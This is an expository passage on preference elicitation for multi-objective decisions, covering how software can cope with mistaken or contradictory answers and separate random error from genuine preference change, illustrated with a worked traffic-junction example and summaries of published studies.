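Adikari and colleagues also tried the method with human teachers, who were the researchers themselves. Each answered 200 questions in under half an hour, following written instructions about which behaviour to prefer. The policies learned from their answers behaved differently, with one taking long strides and the other moving in a low crouch. Because the teachers knew the method and had been told what to prefer, the trial cannot show how consistently other people would answer.

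## Updating the utility model so that one wrong answer does little harm

After each answer, software can either discard every utility function inconsistent with it or keep them all and make the inconsistent ones less probable. Discarding them, called hard elimination, is simple, but one wrong answer can spoil the whole session. Lowering their probability requires a response model but lets later answers outweigh a mistake.

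### The same mistake under both rules

Suppose the decision maker with a weight of 0.6 on drivers mistakenly answers "C over B". Hard elimination removes every weight above 1/2, including the true one. The decision maker then correctly answers "B over D", which requires a weight above 3/7. The software keeps the weights between 3/7 and 1/2 and recommends C. Further correct answers can move the estimate closer to 1/2 but cannot move it above 1/2.

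Bayesian updating multiplies the probability of each weight by the chance that someone with that weight would give the recorded answer, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose w can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and the software starts with a probability of 0.25 for each. Under the logistic model with a noise scale of 1, people with these weights would answer "C over B" with probabilities 0.77, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.23. After the update, the four weights have probabilities of about 0.38, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.12. The average weight is now 0.41, so C has the highest expected utility.

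The correct answer "B over D" changes the probabilities to 0.14, 0.29, 0.33 and 0.23. The true weight is now the most probable, the average is 0.53, and the software recommends B. But a second correct answer, "B over A", would lower the average to 0.49 and return the recommendation to C, because people with low weights also prefer B to A.

How fast the software recovers depends on the noise it assumes. The table shows the probabilities after "C over B" and "B over D" for three noise scales.

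| Assumed noise scale | w = 0.2 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.8 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.00 | C |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.23 | B |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27 | B |

At a scale of 0.1, someone with a weight of 0.6 would choose C over B only 2% of the time, so the software treats the mistake as strong evidence for a lower weight. At a scale of 5, the two answers hardly change anything, and B barely wins. The analyst can at least see that the second result is vague, while the first looks reliable.

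### Polyhedral methods

Marketing researchers developed polyhedral methods, which apply hard elimination to problems with many weights. Each answer rules out the weights on one side of a boundary, and the remaining ones form a polyhedron, whose centre is used as the estimate. The software looks for a question that would leave someone with those central weights roughly indifferent, so that either answer removes about half of the polyhedron. It also tries to cut across the longest axis, where the uncertainty is greatest.

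Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) explain in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* why errors do so much damage here. The original method asks only questions that keep the region from becoming empty, so the person's answers never contradict each other, however many are mistaken. After "C over B", the method would ask only questions that split the weights below 1/2, so it would never return to B and C.

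Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, prove that their version shrinks the region at a guaranteed rate, but they assume every answer is correct. After a mistake, the region would presumably keep shrinking around the wrong weights.

In their probabilistic version, Toubia and colleagues assume that people pick the better option with a fixed probability. If the error rate is 13%, then after the answer "C over B" the software spreads 74% of the probability evenly over the weights below 1/2 and the other 26% evenly over all weights. Half of that 26% falls above 1/2, so the weights above 1/2 keep a total probability of 13%.

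The next answer splits each of these two parts again. After q answers, the software has a region for every subset of answers that it might treat as correct, or 2^q regions, so sixteen answers give 65,536. To keep people from waiting, the software processes the most probable regions first and stops at a time limit.

Toubia and colleagues simulated 1,000 respondents in each of four conditions, with eight questions per respondent. For less accurate respondents with similar tastes, the original method had an average error of 0.877, on a scale where the typical weight has size 1. Allowing for wrong answers only when choosing questions lowered the error to 0.837, while allowing for them only when estimating the weights lowered it to 0.708. An analyst who can change only one part of an existing system should therefore probably change how it estimates the weights.

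Hierarchical Bayes, which also uses other respondents' answers, did better still, with an error of 0.630 on the original questions. It cannot be used when a city has a single decision maker and no data on similar people.

The researchers then tested the methods on 2,255 wine consumers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Each person answered two sets of questions about invented wines, with four wines per question. Later they ranked six cases of wine, and most had a 1 in 200 chance of winning one of the cases they ranked highly. The average correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.350 under the original estimate, 0.366 when the estimate allowed for errors, and 0.411 under hierarchical Bayes. The gain from allowing for errors was not significant overall and was much smaller than in the simulations.

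The exact error rate that the software assumes seems to matter little. In a further simulation, accuracy was almost the same across a wide range of assumed rates and fell only when the software assumed that answers were nearly perfect or nearly random. The simulated respondents followed a logistic model, so a constant error rate was only an approximation for them as well.

### Penalties, flips and likelihoods

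Soft-margin ranking, a machine learning technique, keeps the constraints but allows the software to violate them. The preferred option should score higher than the other by at least a chosen margin, and the software looks for the weights that minimize the total shortfall. It usually also penalizes large weights.

With a margin of one point at the junction, C leads B by 2 − 4w, so "C over B" falls short of the margin by 4w − 1 once w exceeds 1/4. B leads D by 7w − 3, so "B over D" falls short by 4 − 7w as long as w is below 4/7. The total shortfall is smallest at w = 4/7, where B is the best policy. With a margin of only 0.1, every weight between 0.44 and 0.475 satisfies both answers, and the software recommends C. The margin therefore has much the same role as the noise scale in Bayesian updating, and the analyst has to choose it just as carefully.

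*Interactive Decomposition Multi-Objective Optimization via Progressively Learned Value Functions* describes Battiti and Passerini's early use of this kind of ranking in evolutionary optimization. Their system learned a utility function from partial rankings and used it to decide which solutions to keep. It needed few rounds of questions, but the person had to rank relatively many solutions. A basic soft-margin method also returns only one utility function, with no measure of uncertainty.

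Wei and colleagues summarize a different approach by Bertsimas and O'Hair, in which the software may flip a limited number of past answers, treating them as mistakes. If it may flip one of the two answers "C over B" and "B over D", every weight from 0 to 1 remains possible. The software therefore needs more answers before it can rule out any weights, and someone has to decide how many mistakes to expect.

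Maximum likelihood looks for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*, show how it relates to two older rules. All three adjust the weights after an answer by

η × α × (scores of the chosen option − scores of the rejected option),

where η is a step size. The preference perceptron always sets α to 1. The structured perceptron sets it to 1 if the current weights predicted the wrong choice and to 0 otherwise. Under maximum likelihood with logistic errors, α is the probability that the current model gave to the opposite answer.

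If the current weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and the noise scale is 1, the mistake "C over B" has an α of 0.60, the correct and unsurprising answer "B over E" has 0.07, and a slip such as "E over B" has 0.93. Surprising answers therefore move the weights most, which helps correct wrong weights but does harm when the person has clicked the wrong button. Defresne and colleagues' preferred version refits the weights to all the answers after every question, so that a late answer does not count more just because it came last.

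### Choosing by expected regret

A Bayesian method still has to turn its probabilities into a recommendation and a next question. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, do both with expected regret. The expected regret of policy x against policy y is the average, over all possible weights, of

max(0, utility of y − utility of x).

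Expected regret measures how much the decision maker can expect to lose by getting policy x when policy y was available. For each policy, the software finds the rival that gives the largest expected regret. It recommends the policy whose largest expected regret is smallest, then asks the decision maker to compare that policy with its rival.

After the mistaken "C over B", the four weights have probabilities of 0.38, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.12. C's largest expected regret is 0.23, against E, and every other policy's largest is above 0.5, so the software recommends C and asks the decision maker to compare C with E. The decision maker correctly chooses C. This makes low weights less probable, and C's largest expected regret is now 0.33, against B, so the software asks about B and C again. If the decision maker correctly chooses B this time, the software recommends B.

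Here, the procedure returned to the mistaken comparison without any special check for errors, because B could still have been the better option and choosing C instead could have meant a large loss of utility. Under the polyhedral method, there would have been no reason to repeat the comparison.

Finding the strongest rival is easy with five policies, but Bourdache and colleagues worked on problems with about 2^99 possible solutions. Their software represents the probabilities with a sample of 100 sets of weights, groups these into 20 clusters, and uses integer programming to find the rival.

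| Method | Assumption about errors | Computing effort | Too little noise assumed | Too much noise assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyhedral | No errors | One region to update | A mistake excludes the true weights for good | Cannot happen |
| Probabilistic polyhedral | Same error rate for every question | Number of regions doubles with each answer | Close to hard elimination | Answers barely count |
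| Soft-margin ranking | Shortfalls have a price | One optimization per update | Small margin lets a mistake decide close calls | Large margin gives too much weight to lopsided pairs |
| Maximum likelihood | Logistic errors | Milliseconds to choose a question, after preparation | Slips move the weights too far | Weights adjust too little to each answer |
| Expected regret | Normal errors on each comparison | About 4 seconds per question on a large problem | Confident recommendation of the wrong solution | Many more questions before regret falls |

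### Tests with simulated mistakes

Bourdache and colleagues tested their method on 50 random problems in which the software chose from 100 items under a weight limit, with five objectives. Simulated decision makers answered up to 15 questions. When none or 16% of the answers were wrong, the final recommendation averaged at least 98% of the best possible utility. When 24% were wrong, it averaged at least 96%.

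A method based on hard elimination did much worse at the 24% noise level. It asked fewer questions, but its recommendations reached at most 90% of the best utility in three quarters of the 50 problems and never exceeded 94%. That 94% maximum is odd, because some of the short sessions probably contained no mistakes. Bourdache and colleagues compared the two methods only at this noise level, so something other than errors may explain part of the gap. Their simulated people also had an extreme preference, caring about only one of the five objectives.

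Defresne and colleagues compared update rules under noisy answers but did not vary the amount of noise. Twenty simulated decision makers each answered 100 questions about computer configurations or delivery routes. With the researchers' own method of choosing questions, refitting by maximum likelihood left a utility loss of 2.2% on the configurations, compared with 7.7% for the preference perceptron and 8.9% for the structured perceptron. On the routes, the losses were 0.5%, 1.1% and 1.2%, respectively.

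The way questions are chosen matters as well as the update rule. With an older way of choosing them, the preference perceptron did better than maximum likelihood on the configurations, at 6.6% against 8.6%. The simulated answers also came from a Bradley–Terry model, which the maximum-likelihood rule assumes. Even the best combination needed 50 questions on the configurations and 20 on the routes to bring the average loss below 10%, and most people wouldn't answer that many.

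Grillo and Zappalà varied the noise more systematically in *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026). In their method, the person ranks three to five options at a time and places blank cards between them to show how much they prefer each option to the next. The new version treats the ranking and the cards as noisy observations, whereas the older one treats them as hard constraints. The probabilities after one session become the starting point for the next.

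Their study covers 768 combinations of problem size, number of sessions and inconsistency, with 20 simulated decision makers for each. The decision makers had curved value functions that the software could only approximate, so its model was always somewhat wrong, as it would be in practice. To create mistakes, the researchers added an independent random error to the value of every option shown. At the highest level of inconsistency, these errors reversed 21.5% of the comparisons implied by the rankings.

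The version that keeps only the best-fitting value function still reproduced 82% of the true pairwise preferences at that level, compared with 87% when the answers were perfect. It averaged 85%, compared with 81% for the version that keeps a full probability distribution. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the full distribution, because a correct preference counts only partially when the distribution is uncertain about it. Unlike the single function, the full distribution also shows the analyst which rankings are uncertain.

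After one session, the single-function version ranked the truly best option first in 40% of cases, compared with 25% for the older hard-constraint method. Little of this lead comes from handling errors. The single-function version also placed more options at exactly the right rank, and most of that lead was already there with perfect answers, when the figures were 15.0% and 13.1%. At the highest noise level, the hard-constraint method lost more, and the figures were 13.9% and 11.2%. Grillo and Zappalà point out that a single session is the easiest test for hard constraints, since the answers cannot yet contradict those from another session.

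In their results, the share of reversed comparisons rose from 18.7% with three options per set to 24.5% with five, because larger sets contain options that are closer in value. With an unreliable decision maker, several short sessions with small sets worked better than fewer sessions with large sets.

An earlier noise test in evolutionary optimization was simpler. *Interactive Decomposition Multi-Objective Optimization via Progressively Learned Value Functions* (2018) multiplied each score the simulated person gave by a random factor, whose standard deviation started near 0, 0.1 or 0.5 and then shrank. More noise led to solutions further from the preferred one. Lower scores were better, so the noise was smallest for the best solutions, which made the task easier. The 2022 follow-up, *Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank*, replaced scores with pairwise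 comparisons and trained a neural network on them to rank solutions. It also lists methods that still used hard elimination, such as one by Tomczyk and Kadziński that draws random weights and discards those that disagree with the answers.

### Why human errors may do more damage

In all these simulations, the errors are independent and favour no particular solution, so more answers bring the estimate closer to the truth. But human errors often share a cause, such as anchoring or a misread score.

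Suppose the session opened with C, and the decision maker adds half a point to C's value whenever it appears. C then seems worth 6.9 to them, and B 6.8. With a noise scale of 1, they choose C 52% of the time instead of 40%. If the software keeps asking about B and C, its estimate of w settles near 0.475 instead of 0.6, and it recommends C with growing confidence. Raising the assumed noise would slow this but not change where the estimate settles.

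Mathematical guarantees offer little protection here. Grillo and Zappalà prove that their full Bayesian method eventually predicts a person's answers almost as well as the best fixed model chosen in hindsight, whatever the answers are. But if the person leans towards C throughout, the best model for predicting their answers includes that lean, so the method can predict the answers well without finding what would suit the person.

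Early mistakes can also do more harm than later ones. Software that uses earlier answers to pick each question can spend the rest of the session exploring the wrong region if the first few answers are wrong, and people are most likely to err while they are still learning about the problem.

To check how much a recommendation depends on any single answer, an analyst can reverse each answer in turn and repeat the update. In the example with a noise scale of 1, the answers "C over B" and "B over D" led to B. Reversing the first still gives B, but reversing the second lowers the average weight to 0.30 and gives D. One more mistake could have changed the result, so the session should continue. To check for errors with a common cause, the analyst can instead leave out whole groups of answers, such as those given before the decision maker had seen both ends of the front, or all comparisons involving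 the opening policy.

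## Finding and resolving contradictory statements

Sometimes no utility function in the family the software considers fits all the decision maker's answers, so the software has to leave an answer out. A probabilistic model can keep them all by treating each one as a possible mistake. But the decision maker may still want to know which of their statements conflict, and usually only they can say which one to give up.

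### Cycles and conflicts within a family

No utility function can fit a cycle such as "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". A utility function that increases with the scores also can't fit a preference for a policy over one that dominates it.

"A over B" and "D over C" conflict in a weaker sense. No linear utility fits both, because "A over B" requires w above 3/4 and "D over C" requires w below 1/3. But suppose a 9 for drivers keeps queues from blocking the next junction and an 8 for pedestrians meets a national standard, and the decision maker adds one point for each. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A is then worth 7.2, B 6.8, D 6.6 and C 6.4, so both statements hold. This utility is additive but not linear. It is the sum of two values, one from each objective's own value function, which may have jumps and bends.

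Greco et al. (2008) list the wrong utility family as a possible cause of a contradiction, along with mistakes, unstable preferences and missing criteria. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) discusses contradictions as a sign that the chosen model cannot represent the decision maker's preferences. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) constructs cases in which the answers are correct but a wrong model family excludes the true preference.

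### Testing whether any function fits

Linear programming can test whether a family contains a function that fits. For a linear utility, each statement becomes a constraint that the preferred policy must lead by at least ε. With "A over B", "B over C" and "D over C", the constraints are

4w − 3 ≥ ε,  4w − 2 ≥ ε,  1 − 3w ≥ ε,  0 ≤ w ≤ 1.

The software finds the weight w that maximizes ε. If the largest ε is positive, at least one weight fits all the statements. Here the largest ε is −5/7, at w = 4/7, so no weight fits them all.

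A short proof shows which statements conflict. Multiplying the first constraint by 3 and the third by 4, then adding them, cancels the weight and leaves −5 ≥ 7ε, so ε cannot be above −5/7. The proof uses only "A over B" and "D over C", so those two statements conflict even without the others.

For an additive utility, the unknowns are the values of the individual scores, such as the value of an 8 for drivers. *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024) describes this version of the test. The constraints require that a higher score is never worth less than a lower one, and that the values of the best scores on all objectives add up to 1. All three statements now fit, with ε as high as 1/3. One solution assigns all the value to three steps: from 6 to 8 for drivers, from 8 to 9 for drivers, and from 7 to 8 for pedestrians.

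An additive function can reproduce any ranking of the five policies. From each policy to the next, drivers lose something and pedestrians gain something, and the function can value each loss and gain separately. The only contradictions the additive test can detect at this junction are therefore cycles.

### Conflicts and repairs

A minimal conflict is a set of statements that cannot all be true but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. Under a linear utility, the three statements contain two minimal conflicts: "A over B" with "D over C", and "B over C" with "D over C". A repair is a set of statements whose removal makes the rest consistent. Dropping "D over C" resolves both conflicts. The only other repair without unnecessary removals is to drop both "A over B" and "B over C".

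Every repair has to include at least one statement from each minimal conflict. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) use the same relationship for conflicting goals in planning and note that the number of conflicts and repairs can grow exponentially with the number of goals.

To find the smallest repair, the software gives each statement a switch y that is either 0 or 1 and minimizes y₁ + y₂ + y₃ subject to

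4w − 3 + My₁ ≥ ε,  4w − 2 + My₂ ≥ ε,  1 − 3w + My₃ ≥ ε,

where ε is now a small fixed number, such as 0.01. M is large enough that setting a switch to 1 makes its constraint true for every weight. No lead here is ever below −3, so M = 4 is enough. The best solution sets only y₃ to 1, which drops "D over C". Adding the constraint y₃ ≤ 0 rules that solution out, and the next run sets y₁ and y₂ to 1. After ruling out that pair too, the software finds no further solution, so the list is complete.

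Greco et al. describe the sets found this way as the cause of the incompatibility. This can be misleading, because "D over C" is reasonable by itself. A decision maker who sees only the smallest repair may think the software has found their mistake, when it has only found the fewest changes that make their answers consistent.

### Letting the decision maker choose a repair

*Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model* (Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues, 2003) lets the decision maker choose which statements to drop when they contradict each other. The decision maker adds one statement at a time. Because the earlier statements were consistent, dropping the newest one always resolves the contradiction. The software keeps the newest statement and looks for sets of older ones that could be dropped instead, starting with the smallest. It also lists larger sets,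 because someone may prefer to give up two unimportant statements rather than one important one.

The paper that gives the method with switches also gives one that needs only linear programming. Suppose "D over C" is the newest statement at the junction. D's lead over C is 1 − 3w, and the older statements keep w at 3/4 or above, so the lead is at most −1.25. The software removes "A over B" because that statement sets the limit. "B over C" still keeps w at 1/2 or above, so the lead is at most −0.5. Once the software removes "B over C" as well, the lead can rise to 1, and the two removed statements are the second repair.

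The paper's main example sorts 39 firms into five categories by risk of failure. The data are adapted from a real banking application, but the decision maker is invented. This person has said, among other things, that firm 1 belongs in the safest category and that criterion 3 matters at least as much as criterion 4. When they then place firm 31 in the second-riskiest category, no set of weights fits all their statements. The software lists three ways to fix this by changing a single statement: move firm 1 to a riskier category, move firm 31 to a safer one, or drop the claim about the criteria. The decision maker loosens the newest statement to allow firm 31 in either the second- or third-riskiest category.

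The same method can answer "why not?" questions. The decision maker next asks why firm 39 cannot be in the middle category. The software adds that placement as a trial statement and finds that accepting it would require giving up either the placement of firm 1 or the claim that criterion 2 matters at least as much as criterion 6. The placement of firm 1 was also involved in the first conflict, so the decision maker has good reason to reconsider it.

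This approach is still in use. *Empathic network learning for multi-expert emergency decision-making under incomplete and inconsistent information* (2025) finds sets of troublesome statements with a similar program and lets the decision makers choose which to remove.

### Robust ordinal regression and NEMO

Robust ordinal regression, the method of Greco et al., keeps every additive function that fits the statements instead of choosing one. A preference is necessary if it holds under all these functions and possible if it holds under at least one. With the three junction statements, "A over C" is necessary because it follows from "A over B" and "B over C", while "A over D" and "D over A" are both possible.

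If no function fits all of the decision maker's statements, these definitions become meaningless. Hüllermeier and Słowiński then let the decision maker revise some statements, continue with functions that fit imperfectly, or use a more complex model.

NEMO combines robust ordinal regression with an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of solutions over many generations. Every few generations, the user compares two solutions. *Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization with Choquet Integral Preference Model* (Branke, Corrente and colleagues, 2015) presents a version, NEMO-II-Ch, that responds to a conflict by changing the model. It starts with linear functions and switches to a Choquet integral as soon as no linear function fits the user's answers. With two objectives on a common scale, the Choquet integral uses one set of weights when a policy scores higher for drivers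 and another when it scores higher for pedestrians.

The three junction statements would trigger the switch. A Choquet integral fits them if, for example, drivers get a weight of 0.8 when they score higher than pedestrians and 0.3 when they score lower. A is then worth 7.6, B 7.4, D 6.8 and C 6.7.

Branke and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who judged solutions by a weighted Chebyshev rule, which depends on the worst weighted objective. On one two-objective problem, the version limited to linear functions did not converge to the right solution, while NEMO-II-Ch did well. On a five-objective problem, NEMO-II-Ch did much better than every method they compared it with. Starting with linear functions also worked better than starting with the more flexible ones.

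These tests suit the method because the users followed a fixed rule that linear functions cannot represent, so switching was the right response to a conflict. A real person could trigger the same switch by clicking the wrong button once.

### Comparing the responses

The choice of response can change the recommendation completely. The table assumes that the decision maker gave the three statements in the order "A over B", "B over C", "D over C".

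| Response | Recommendation at the junction | When it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Depends on the new answers | A slip is likely |
| Drop the fewest statements | A | One answer clashes with many others |
| Drop the oldest | D or E | The person has learned a lot since the early answers |
| Drop the least confident | Depends on the stated confidence | The person rated each answer when giving it |
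| Relax the margin | B | The conflict is small |
| Enlarge the utility family | A or E, with a Choquet integral | The person repeats the same answers when asked again |

The most natural response to a contradiction is to ask again, but it is easy to do this unfairly. Suppose the decision maker really prefers D to C and gives a wrong answer 13% of the time. If the software asks about C and D up to three more times and stops as soon as the answer is "C over D", it has a 34% chance of getting that answer. The software should instead ask again about every statement in the conflict, with the number of repetitions fixed in advance.

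Dropping the fewest statements favours whatever the software asked about most. If it had asked about D and C and about other pairs near the pedestrian end of the front, "A over B" might have been the statement to drop. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* allows a fixed share of the answers to be wrong, much as Bertsimas and O'Hair do. With one mistake allowed among the three junction statements, only weights above 3/4 remain, so this rule also leads to A.

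Dropping the oldest statements may discard good evidence. At the junction, removing "A over B" does not resolve the contradiction, so "B over C" has to be removed too, and the recommendation then depends on a single answer. If that answer was a mistake, the software moves to the wrong end of the front. Dropping old statements makes more sense when there are other signs that the person's preference has changed.

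Using confidence to resolve conflicts requires the person to rate each answer before any conflict appears, because seeing one may make them less sure of whichever statement the software shows first. Greco et al. suggest adding statements in order of confidence and stopping before the first level that causes a conflict. Suppose the person is most sure of "B over C", less sure of "D over C" and least sure of "A over B". If adding "D over C" causes a conflict, the software keeps only "B over C", and A and B remain possible. It also ignores "A over B", although that statement is compatible with "B over C". People can also be confident and wrong, for example when an anchor influenced their answer.

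*Dealing with inconsistent judgments in multiple criteria sorting models* (Mousseau, Dias and Figueira, 2004) combines confidence ratings with the option of loosening statements instead of deleting them. In its constructed example, a decision maker places eleven firms in risk categories, and there are eleven minimal repairs. Each repair changes at least five placements, and none changes only placements marked "not so confident". If a real decision maker had to change nearly half of their answers, the problem would more likely lie in the sorting model than in the answers.

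Relaxing the margin means allowing the preferred policy to score slightly lower than the other. At the junction, the smallest allowance that works for every statement is 5/7 of a point. This leaves only w = 4/7, at which B is the best policy and the model contradicts two of the decision maker's three statements, "A over B" and "D over C". If the software limits the total shortfall instead of the largest one, the weight moves to 3/4, where A and B tie. An analyst who relaxes the margin should therefore tell the decision maker which of their statements the model no longer reproduces.

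Enlarging the utility family can hide mistakes. Suppose the decision maker puts a weight of 0.8 on drivers and answered "D over C" by accident. Dropping that answer leads to A. A Choquet integral fits all three answers, but then E could also be the best policy. If drivers get a weight of 0.76 when they score higher and 0.1 when pedestrians do, E is worth 8.2 and A 7.3. The software now has to ask more questions to rule out E, which is at the opposite end of the front from A. Branke and colleagues warn that a model that is too flexible cannot generalize, and give the general additive model as an example. At the junction, it would fit any set of answers without a cycle, but could predict new answers only by combining old ones.

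### Does asking people to resolve conflicts help?

Most tests with people concern the analytic hierarchy process, in which people say how many times better one option is than another. Contradictions are common here because the numbers have to multiply correctly. If a train is twice as good as a coach and a coach is three times as good as a taxi, the train has to be six times as good as the taxi. Someone who says "four times" contradicts their earlier answers, even though their ranking of the three options is consistent.

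Linares (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, had 18 graduate students compare cars and then used an algorithm to remove the inconsistencies from their answers. *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries* reports that most of the students did not think the corrected results represented their preferences better.

A later experiment, reported by Ishizaka and Antoniades in *Are inconsistent decision better?*, also asked people to correct their own answers. It had 62 people compare ways of travelling to Gatwick airport and the distances of five cities from Portsmouth, whose correct values are known. If someone's answers were too inconsistent, the software pointed out the most inconsistent comparison and invited them to change it, then moved on to the next. Each of these participants later chose between three rankings without knowing how the researchers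 had produced them.

| Ranking | Preferred for travel | Preferred for distances | Closest to the true distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Corrected by the person | 13 | 18 | 6 |
| Corrected automatically | 14 | 4 | 7 |

Inviting people to revise their answers made the answers more consistent in every case, but not clearly better. For travel, preferences were split almost evenly. For distances, the original answers were most often the closest to the truth, although their average errors were nearly the same as those of the answers people had corrected themselves. Ishizaka and Antoniades question whether reducing inconsistency this way is worth the effort.

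The results show that people will make their answers more consistent when software prompts them to, and that greater consistency is weak evidence of a better answer. They do not show that asking is always useless. The experiment used a numerical threshold for inconsistency, which the researchers call arbitrary, and many corrections probably changed the numbers without changing the order of the options. By contrast, resolving "A over B" against "D over C" can move the recommendation from one end of the front to the other.

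Some tools apply that pressure throughout the session. Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, propose an algorithm that blocks strong local inconsistencies as someone enters their judgements. They tested it with simulations, which cannot show whether people start giving answers just to satisfy the software. Such a tool also prevents the analyst from seeing conflicts that could reveal a wrong model.

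### Explaining a conflict in ordinary language

Recent tools use language models to explain conflicts. In Fouilhé and colleagues' system, a planning algorithm finds the conflicts, and language models translate the user's questions and the algorithm's answers. For example, if the plan includes a child's sports match and the user asks how to find time to cook dinner, the system can reply that they would need to cancel the match. In a pilot study, people without special training often struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added a component that suggests some.

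*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) does something similar for written rules about how a system should behave. In a preliminary study, two small groups that included ethicists and lawyers resolved all the conflicts and redundancies within 25 minutes with the tool, but only half of the errors without it. The average time per error fell by 63%. This shows that explanations can speed up fixing errors, but not that the groups chose the right repairs.

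Neither tool was designed for preference answers. Dinner and the match clash because there is only one evening, but "A over B" and "D over C" clash only because the software assumes fixed weights, so an explanation has to mention that assumption. Quadt and colleagues instead show the user the whole preference model as a decision tree. The tree helps people see what the software has concluded but does not list which answers clash. If someone answers both "B over C" and "C over B", the two answers cancel out in the score that determines where the tree splits.

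At the junction, the analyst should first repeat the conflicting comparisons among other questions, without mentioning the conflict. If the answers stay the same, the analyst can explain what they imply: "Choosing A over B means that one point for drivers is worth more than three for pedestrians. Choosing D over C means that one point for pedestrians is worth more than two for drivers. Is there something about A or D that these scores leave out?" The decision maker might mention the queues and the national standard, which would justify adding those two bonuses to the model. They might also withdraw one of the statements, or say that both are true and they cannot explain why. The analyst should accept that last answer too, keep the original statements in the record, and show the decision maker which policies each repair would lead to.

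## Telling random error from a real change of preference

An analyst who repeats a comparison and gets a different answer still has to find out whether the decision maker made a mistake or changed their mind.

Suppose the decision maker chose B over C last week and chooses C over B today. If 10% of their answers to this question are wrong, they would contradict themselves 18% of the time with a fixed preference and 82% of the time with a reversed one. The contradiction is therefore evidence of a change, but if only one preference in ten reverses within a week, the probability that this one did is about a third.

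Asking twice on each occasion is much more informative. If the decision maker chose B both times last week and C both times today, the probability of a real change rises to 82%, because someone with a fixed preference would have had to make the same mistake twice on one day and no mistakes on the other. But if 20% of answers are wrong, the same four answers give a probability of only 47%.

### The true-and-error approach

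The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and colleagues have developed this idea into the true-and-error approach. *The individual true and error model* (Schramm, 2020) traces it back to a 1971 paper by Lichtenstein and Slovic. The researcher groups questions into short blocks and asks each important question twice per block, with other questions in between. The method assumes that true preferences stay the same within a block but may differ between blocks, so it counts any disagreement between the two answers to a question within a block as error.

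As with the repeated survey questions, if each answer is wrong with probability e, two answers in the same block disagree with probability

D = 2e(1 − e).

If the true preference differs between two blocks, the answers disagree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 1 − D. Suppose a share c of preferences differ between the blocks. The disagreement between blocks is then

(1 − c)D + c(1 − D) = D + c(1 − 2D).

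For example, suppose a decision maker gives different answers to 18% of repeated questions within blocks and 34% between blocks. The within-block rate implies an error rate of 10%, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The between-block rate is 0.16 higher, and dividing this difference by 1 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.64 gives c = 0.25, so about a quarter of the preferences changed between blocks.

This estimate misses any preference that changed and then changed back. It also does not measure how large the changes were. If the weight on drivers falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the preference between B and C reverses, although neither policy is ever ahead by more than 0.08 points.

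Counting how often someone chose each policy cannot replace this comparison. The table shows two people who both choose B over C 60% of the time. One always prefers B but often makes mistakes. The other makes few mistakes but prefers B in only some blocks, and their preference in each block is independent of their preference in the previous one.

| Person | B twice in a block | C twice in a block | Disagreement within blocks | Disagreement between blocks |
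|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers B, 40% errors | 36% | 16% | 48% | 48% |
| Prefers B in 62.5% of blocks, 10% errors | 51% | 31% | 18% | 48% |

Real people sometimes change their answers far more dramatically. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, describe earlier experiments by Birnbaum and Bahra in which people chose between gambles in many sessions. By the seventh session of the first day, all 60 of one participant's answers fitted a consistent set of rankings. In the eighth session, a week later, all 60 were reversed. Several other participants reversed all 20 answers in a set between sessions, yet rarely contradicted themselves within a session. Even someone guessing at random would reverse all 20 only about once in a million comparisons, so random error cannot explain the reversals. But these people need not have come to value money differently. They may have switched to a different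 rule for answering, such as always taking the safer gamble.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The simple calculation assumes that all questions are equally difficult, errors are independent, people do not remember their earlier answers, and the error rate stays constant. If any of these assumptions is false, the calculation can detect a change of preference that did not happen or miss one that did. The table gives the disagreement rates and the estimated change in several such cases.

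| What happens | Within blocks | Between blocks | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 18% | 34% | 25% | 25% |
| One preference in ten changes within a block | 24% | 34% | 19% | 25% |
| Only close pairs change, but the analyst pools all pairs | 21% | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| The analyst uses easier pairs for the repeats within blocks | 10% | 32% | 28% | None |
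| The person misreads a score throughout one block in ten | 18% | 30% | 18% | None |
| The person remembers and repeats half their answers within a block | 9% | 18% | 11% | None |
| Errors rise from 10% to 20%, and only the first block has repeats | 18% | 26% | 13% | None |

Differences in difficulty between pairs can hide a change of preference or be mistaken for one. In the third row, half the pairs are lopsided, with 5% errors and no changes, and half are close, with 20% errors and changes in half of them. This is realistic because a small shift in someone's weights reverses close pairs first. Pooling the pairs hides part of the change, so the analyst should calculate the result separately for close and lopsided pairs. In the fourth row, the analyst mistakes a difference in difficulty for a change. Using the same pairs within and between blocks would prevent this. With enough data, the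 analyst can also estimate a separate error rate for each choice from its repeats, as Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) did in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*.

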